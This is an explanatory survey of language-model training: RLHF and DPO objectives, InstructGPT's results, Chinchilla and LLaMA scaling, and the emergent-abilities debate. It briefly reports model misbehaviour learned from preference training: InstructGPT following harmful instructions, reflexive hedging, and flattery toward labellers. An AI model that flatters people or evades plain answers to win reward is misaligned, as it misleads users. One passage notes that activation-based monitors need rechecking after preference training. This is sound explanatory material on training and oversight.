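$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big)$$

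The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for changing the probabilities of answers, and β sets its strength. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it trained on, so without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange answers that score well but nobody likes. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, since the way to maximise the reward alone would be to write the highest-scoring answer every time.

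A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the only possible answers are "No", with a reward of 2, and "Yes", with a reward of 1. The starting model has absorbed the myth and gives "No" a probability of 0.2. The best model under the objective depends on β:

| β | Probability of "No" after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 |
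| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | More than 0.999 |

With a strong penalty the model hardly changes, and with a weak one it almost always gives the answer with the higher reward.

### What the labellers preferred

On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 knew more than the small model, but on ordinary requests people valued a willingness to answer the question more than the extra knowledge.

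The team checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair. The test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so the team also tested prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. The team also compared labellers who had produced training data with labellers who had not, and both groups liked InstructGPT about equally.

Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, the most common tasks in research datasets, made up about 18%. This helps to explain why labellers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data in almost four out of five comparisons.

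On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but about as many without that instruction, and far more when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues considered this readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. It arose because they had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, although they told them to put truth and harmlessness first in the final tests.

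The labels probably caused some new faults. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed several factors and possible outcomes. The team suspected that labellers had rewarded modest, qualified answers and that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. Preference training can teach flattery in the same way if labellers like answers that agree with them.

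InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and little of it concerned code. The team didn't measure this generalization systematically, but it matters for alignment because people cannot supervise a model on every task it might perform.

### The alignment tax and a remedy

Preference training made InstructGPT worse on some benchmarks where GPT-3 had done well, including translating from French and answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if alignment makes a model less capable, developers and users have a reason to choose the unaligned one.

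Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during step 3. They added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text:

$$\text{objective}=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining data}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the earlier objective with the penalty written out for a single answer, and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Adding the pretraining text reduced the drops in performance on every dataset tested and hardly affected labellers' preferences. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still lower on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the β penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores. OpenAI later found that preference training caused almost no loss in GPT-4's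 exam results, though it made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right.

The whole procedure took far less compute than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending on alignment was then more cost-effective than spending on a larger model.

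### Whose preferences?

The "human preferences" were the judgements of about 40 contractors. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, usually only one contractor judged the answers to each prompt, so the data often could not show whether others would have disagreed.

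The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers counted as well as those of the labellers. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which requests appeared in the data, and OpenAI had drawn the first customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. A customer's interests can also conflict with those of its users. For example, a company may want users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which the users may not want.

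Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model to one particular group for one application, and thought it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences with a single system. They raised the option of building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though such models might still affect people outside the group. The finding that preference training works still stands, but the method leaves open who should judge the model's outputs, and a model can score very well with its judges while serving other people badly.

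### DPO: preference training without a reward model

RLHF is awkward to run because developers have to train a separate reward model, generate new answers throughout training, and control an often unstable algorithm. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a language model can learn directly from the comparisons. Their method, DPO, algebraically rewrites the RLHF objective so that it no longer requires a separate reward model.

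For any reward r, the RLHF objective on a prompt x can take the form

$$-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π_r. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. We can calculate the table for the arthritis question this way, but in practice nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write.

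DPO gets rid of Z by turning the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model in training, π_θ, and the starting model:

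$$L_{DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

An answer's reward is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. In the arthritis question, suppose 73% of people prefer "No" and β is 0.5. The starting model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 and "Yes" 0.8.

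| Current probability of "No" | Implied reward of "No" | Implied reward of "Yes" | Predicted share who prefer "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 62% |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.41 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% |

The loss is lowest where the prediction matches the data, at a probability of 0.65. Ideal RLHF reached the same value with β = 0.5 and a reward difference of 1. But if a single labeller had judged the pair, the data would be unanimous and the loss would keep falling as the probability of "No" approached 1. The outcome would then depend on the model's other training data and on when training stopped.

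Each update in direct preference optimization raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the two answers wrongly. This weighting seems important, because a version without it could make the model degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the method's main advantages.

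Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, mostly on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker, because the ready-made PPO model they tried was no better than an untuned one, so they used another method as a substitute for PPO. These results show that DPO can match RLHF on small models, but Rafailov and colleagues left tests on models many times larger to others.

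### Feedback that only capable models can use

All of these methods need a model that is already somewhat capable. Labellers can only prefer a good answer if the model sometimes writes one, and InstructGPT's reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a new final layer. As models improved, researchers could use them for more of the training process.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a comparison between outputs carries much less information than a sentence of feedback such as "you left out why she was angry", if the model can act on it. To test which GPT-3 models could act on such feedback, they gave the models sentences with up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

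| Estimated parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Only the largest models managed it reasonably often, and instruction training did not help them. Exact matching is strict, so the smaller models may have made partial corrections that the scores don't reflect. Still, a model that fails more than nine times in ten is of little use for rewriting training data.

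The team then wrote comments on just 100 summaries by the largest InstructGPT model. The model wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the team kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. They then trained GPT-3 on the revisions they had kept. Judges preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, and InstructGPT's 35% of the time. The test used only 100 posts, so the margin of error is about five points, but the 16-point gain over InstructGPT is much larger than that.

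In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then replaces people in judging which answers are less harmful. Rafailov and colleagues described such methods as requiring little more from people than the written standard. The model must be able to interpret that standard and apply it to answers that nobody has labelled.

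OpenAI used the same ability to train GPT-4. It gave GPT-4 a prompt, an answer and a written rubric, and had it classify the answer zero-shot, for instance as a proper refusal of a harmful request or a needless refusal of a harmless one. OpenAI called these classifiers rule-based reward models and used their output to raise or lower the reward during RLHF. Three years earlier, the best zero-shot models had struggled to tell whether one sentence followed from another.

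Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but that it rated longer and more repetitive summaries more highly than they did. Asking it to consider conciseness brought its judgements closer to theirs. A developer who used such judgements as rewards without checking them would train a model to write longer, more repetitive text.

### Preference methods in 2026

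Researchers in 2026 still use both PPO and DPO, along with several newer methods. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of these methods to three small open models. The table shows scores for two of the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions with follow-ups, for which another language model marks the answers out of 10.

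| Method | How it differs | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | Rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | Learns directly from pairs | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | Like DPO, but without the starting model in the loss | 6.62 | 7.33 |
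| KTO | Uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | Combines imitation and preferences in one loss | 2.12 | 5.41 |

ORPO scored far lower than the other methods, and the differences among the rest are too small to name a winner. The models had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so they had less to gain than GPT-3 did in 2022, and ORPO's low scores may come from this particular set-up. The comparison also doesn't show which methods the largest laboratories use in their own products.

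Preference-training methods that produced similar scores changed the models' internals in different ways. Sinha and colleagues tested how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers using a model's internal activations. KTO and GRPO made this easier, while DPO made it harder in both Llama and Qwen, even though its MT-Bench scores were slightly above those of the original models. Anyone who monitors a model through its activations would therefore have to recheck the monitor after preference training.

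## Chinchilla, PaLM and LLaMA: more data for each parameter, 2022–2023

Preference training took OpenAI very little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3. In 2022, a team at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, found that developers were using pretraining compute inefficiently because their models had too many parameters for the amount of text they learned from. A year later, Meta trained its LLaMA models on even more text per parameter than DeepMind had used, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

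### Why developers favoured size

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so with fixed compute, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. On this estimate, ten times the compute should go to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Large models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to build a very large one and stop training long before its loss levelled off.

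Developers mostly made models larger without increasing the training data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token for each parameter.

### More than 400 training runs

To check the estimate, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They worked out the best division of compute in three ways:

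1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. Very small models had too little capacity and very large ones saw too little text, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all the runs.

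The first method gave an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens, the second 0.49 and 0.51, and the third 0.46 and 0.54. All three mean that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both.

The first two methods also gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI used. The ratio gives a quick way to find the best size for a budget:

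$$C\approx 6N\times 20N=120N^2,\qquad N\approx\sqrt{C/120}.$$

For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, this comes to about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's rule gave a model size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gave about 2.9 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

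### Two sources of avoidable loss

The formula in the third method is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected a mistake in the fit, giving E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

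The table uses these values to compare Gopher with Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test its advice.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Predicted loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss from limited text | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Total avoidable loss | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so making it larger would have helped very little. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but the extra text lowers it by more.

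The same formula explains why parameters and tokens should grow together. Adding 1% to N lowers the size term by about α per cent, and adding 1% to D lowers the text term by about β per cent. Either change costs 1% more compute, so at the best division the two must save the same amount of loss:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

If one side is larger, the developer can lower the loss by moving compute to that side. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

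$$N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With the corrected values, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49. Both are close to 0.5 because α and β are nearly equal, which means that the returns from extra parameters and extra text diminish at nearly the same rate.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests, with GPT-3 for comparison.

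| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0 | 14.6 | 10.1 | 16.6 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 64 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 0 | 64.3 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 64 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 0 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
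| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla also averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, compared with 54.4% for Gopher, and scored lower than Gopher on only four. Yet the formula predicts a loss of about 2 for both models, with Chinchilla's only about 0.03 lower, so a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores.

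On Natural Questions, Chinchilla gained about 19 points from examples in the prompt and Gopher about 18, although Chinchilla was only a quarter of the size. Brown and colleagues had found that larger models often gained more from examples, but they had trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they could not have seen the effect of training on more.

The division of compute between parameters and data explains only part of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training and had a slightly different tokenizer. In a test on models with 680 million parameters, the new algorithm and the added precision clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. They had only two large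 models to compare and none of intermediate size.

### Why the two estimates differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which produces much of the final improvement. Most of Kaplan's runs were planned for about 130 billion tokens. The loss measured early in such a run is higher than the loss from a run planned to end at that point, because the shorter run would already have lowered its learning rate.

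This penalises short runs. With little compute, the best choice is often a fairly large model trained for a short time, so the penalty makes the best model size look smaller than it is. The penalty fades as compute increases and the best runs get longer, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

Later work found that this was probably not the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, matched Hoffmann's exponent in small experiments without lowering the learning rate. They traced the difference mainly to Kaplan using small models and leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. Embeddings make up more than a third of the smallest model in Hoffmann's study but only about 1% of the largest. Leaving them out makes small models look even smaller, which again exaggerates how fast the best size grows.

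Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with about a thousand times as much compute. They traced the discrepancy between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results to uncounted compute in the network's last layer, poorly tuned settings and the length of the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which would be the whole training run of an 80-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

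### Does the ratio of 20 hold up?

The published formula from Hoffmann's third method implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave about 20 and the team trained Chinchilla at 20. The formula's margin of error was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin that narrow would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The new fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding also made the published formula less accurate, because writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 changes the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

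Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind study were ambiguous, by up to 15% for some models. Under all three interpretations of the counts, the best ratio stayed close to 20 training tokens per parameter. The advice therefore held despite several errors in the original study. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

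### PaLM and LLaMA

Google introduced PaLM in 2022, in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. It trained the largest version on 780 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, but that version had about 3.1 times as many parameters.

Meta's LLaMA followed in early 2023, in four versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Meta trained them only on publicly available text. Filtered web pages made up 82% of it, and the rest came from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta also borrowed several small improvements to the network from earlier models, including one from PaLM.

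The next table applies C ≈ 6ND to these models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 20 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 0.4 | 149 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 | 77 |
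| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 | 21 |

PaLM was trained with more than four times the compute of Chinchilla but on fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. LLaMA-65B is close to Chinchilla in every column, while the two smaller LLaMA models were trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

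Scores for PaLM and LLaMA come from the LLaMA paper, which took most of its figures for other developers' models from their own publications.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Chinchilla | PaLM-540B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 23.0 | – | 29.3 | 23.4 | 31.0 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 29.9 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 39.9 |
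| TriviaQA (filtered version) | 0 | – | 55.4 | – | 56.6 | 68.2 |
| TriviaQA (filtered version) | 64 | – | 64.6 | – | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 0 | 60.5 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| How a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 0 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| Winogrande | 0 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 0 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Several | – | – | 56.5 | 17.8 | 50.9 |

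LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests on which both were evaluated, and on Natural Questions at every number of examples tested. It was trained with about a quarter of the compute and had less than a tenth of the parameters. The result shows that a model's size had become a poor guide to its ability, but it does not isolate the effect of more tokens, because some of the gain must come from the improved network and from different, more recent text.

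PaLM-540B clearly outscored LLaMA-65B on BoolQ, Winogrande and GSM8K. It also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where Touvron and colleagues suspected that LLaMA did worse because it had trained on far fewer books. LLaMA-65B matched or beat PaLM on most of the other tests with less than a quarter of the compute. More text also helped PaLM. When Google trained the 62-billion-parameter version for longer, the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved rose from 15.9% to 23.7%, close to PaLM-540B's 26.2%.

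Size may still matter for learning from examples in the prompt. On Natural Questions, the smallest LLaMA scored higher than GPT-3 without examples (16.8% to 14.6%), but GPT-3 scored higher with 64 examples (29.9% to 26.1%). This fits Brown's suggestion that larger models make better use of examples. But it is only one test, and an unclear instruction may have lowered GPT-3's zero-shot score.

The results on RACE, the English exams that GPT-3 had done badly on, show that scores from different papers may not be comparable. Chinchilla scored 82.3% on the high-school exams with DeepMind's prompt format. With OpenAI's format and no examples, LLaMA-65B, a similar model, scored 51.6%, and PaLM-540B scored 49.1%. Examples had added only about a point to GPT-3's score, so most of the 30-point gap between Chinchilla and LLaMA probably comes from the format. GPT-3's low score on RACE may also have been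 largely due to its prompt.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and also scored higher on TruthfulQA, with 43.6% against 29.5% without examples and 66.7% against 43.7% with ten. This result does not fit Lin and colleagues' explanation that larger GPT-3 models were less truthful because they predicted web text better. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that better modelling of the pretraining text can by itself improve truthfulness.

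LLaMA's answers also became more truthful with size, without preference training. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 29% at 7 billion parameters to 53% at 65 billion, compared with 25% for GPT-3. The prompt probably helped, because Touvron's team copied the question-and-answer style that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Trained models, rather than people, judged the answers. Even so, GPT-3's decline in truthfulness with size was evidently not an inevitable result of better text prediction, though 53% is still a poor score for a system that people might use to look things up.

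Training on more text made no clear difference to toxicity. An automatic classifier rated Chinchilla's unprompted writing about as toxic as Gopher's. Within the LLaMA family, toxicity rose with size, most of all when the prompt asked for polite, respectful and unbiased text. The average score on those prompts rose from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest, so the larger base model was no better at following that instruction. The largest model was slightly more toxic with the request than without it.

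### Why LLaMA trained past the optimum

DeepMind's rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterward. That takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model uses less compute whenever someone uses it. By the rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should train on about 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. Stopping earlier would have saved training compute but left them with a worse model that took just as much compute to run.

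We can use the corrected formula to estimate when extra training saves as much compute as it uses. Suppose a developer wants a model half Chinchilla's size to reach the loss that the formula predicts for Chinchilla.

| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for the same loss | 1.4 trillion | About 3.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
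| Compute for each token in use | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 0.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP |

The smaller model costs 30% more to train but half as much to run, so it becomes cheaper overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. For a developer who expects less use than that, the larger model is cheaper. Smaller models also need less memory. LLaMA-13B could run on a single graphics processor of a type already several years old, so many university groups could use it.

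Sardana and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use to DeepMind's formula. They assumed that a model answers each request once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered models that make several attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

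$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as ten passes through a 7-billion-parameter model. If the small model solves a problem 10% of the time, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of solving it at least once. Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off between model size and number of attempts to 106 models. They found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some such models, which did better than models trained at DeepMind's ratio, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

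All of their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so the advice for large models is an extrapolation. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. In practice someone has to pick out the right attempt, which is easy when the attempts are programs that can be tested and hard when they are essays.

### Released weights and Alpaca

GPT-3's customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back, but Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights (its parameters) on request for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. People outside the large companies could now retrain a model that rivalled GPT-3, or study its internal workings.

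Touvron and colleagues had already briefly instruction-tuned LLaMA-65B, which raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. In March 2023, Taori and colleagues at Stanford University showed that outsiders could instruction-tune a LLaMA model cheaply. They used 175 tasks written by people as examples for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 similar instructions with answers. They then trained LLaMA-7B to imitate the answers, creating Alpaca. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

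In a small blind comparison, members of the Alpaca team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is weak evidence of equal ability, because the judges had helped to build Alpaca and most of the requests were for everyday writing, where people can easily mistake a fluent answer for a good one. Alpaca also made up facts. Still, OpenAI had needed about 40 contractors to make InstructGPT, while Alpaca learned much of the same behaviour by imitating a model that OpenAI had already trained on human preferences.

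DPO appeared two months later and removed the need for a separate reward model, so preference training also became practical for small groups. Much of the research on how models learn from prompts also depended on open weights. Todd's team added function vectors inside Llama 2, and Crosbie and Shutova switched off attention heads in Llama 3, neither of which is possible through a text-only interface.

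### Tokens per parameter in 2026

Small models are now trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla or the first LLaMA. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected figures for 257 base models whose developers had published both parameter and training-token counts. Among ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, or 52 times Chinchilla's ratio. For those with 10 to 100 billion, it was about 210. Van Duijn and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at roughly 1,900.

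*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens, or 24,000 tokens per parameter. That is about 1,200 times Chinchilla's ratio of 20.

Developers can't train very large models on as many tokens per parameter, because there isn't enough text. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would need 520 trillion tokens. Huang and colleagues think the main limit on pretraining is now high-quality text rather than compute. Developers respond by training on their best text several times, which works fairly well at first, but each further pass adds less. In one of Huang's models, with 134 million parameters, four passes over the same text were worth one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh text, depending on how much text there was to repeat.

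## Do abilities emerge suddenly? The dispute since 2022

Chinchilla scored more than ten points higher than Gopher on BIG-bench, though its predicted loss was only slightly lower. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions, while its loss fell smoothly. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether jumps like these are real changes in what models can do or result from the way testers score them. The answer affects how well anyone can predict a larger model's abilities before training it.

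### The claim and its strongest cases

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They took the general idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and collected dozens of examples from earlier papers. When scores on an emergent ability are plotted against training compute, they stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. Extending the flat part of the line would wrongly predict that larger models will fail too.

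The table gives some of their cases, with the smallest model in each family that scored clearly above guessing.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
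| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The thresholds vary between model families. On a test that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 began to do better than guessing at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues said that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data could lower it. They also counted instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompts as emergent, because these helped only large models in the experiments they cited.

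The most instructive case is the Word in Context benchmark, on which GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing when given one example, even with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause. PaLM has the same design, but its score rose clearly above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence about what a larger model of the same type could do. PaLM's scores are also poor evidence of how abrupt the change was, because there was no PaLM model between those two sizes, and the larger one took nearly ten times the compute.

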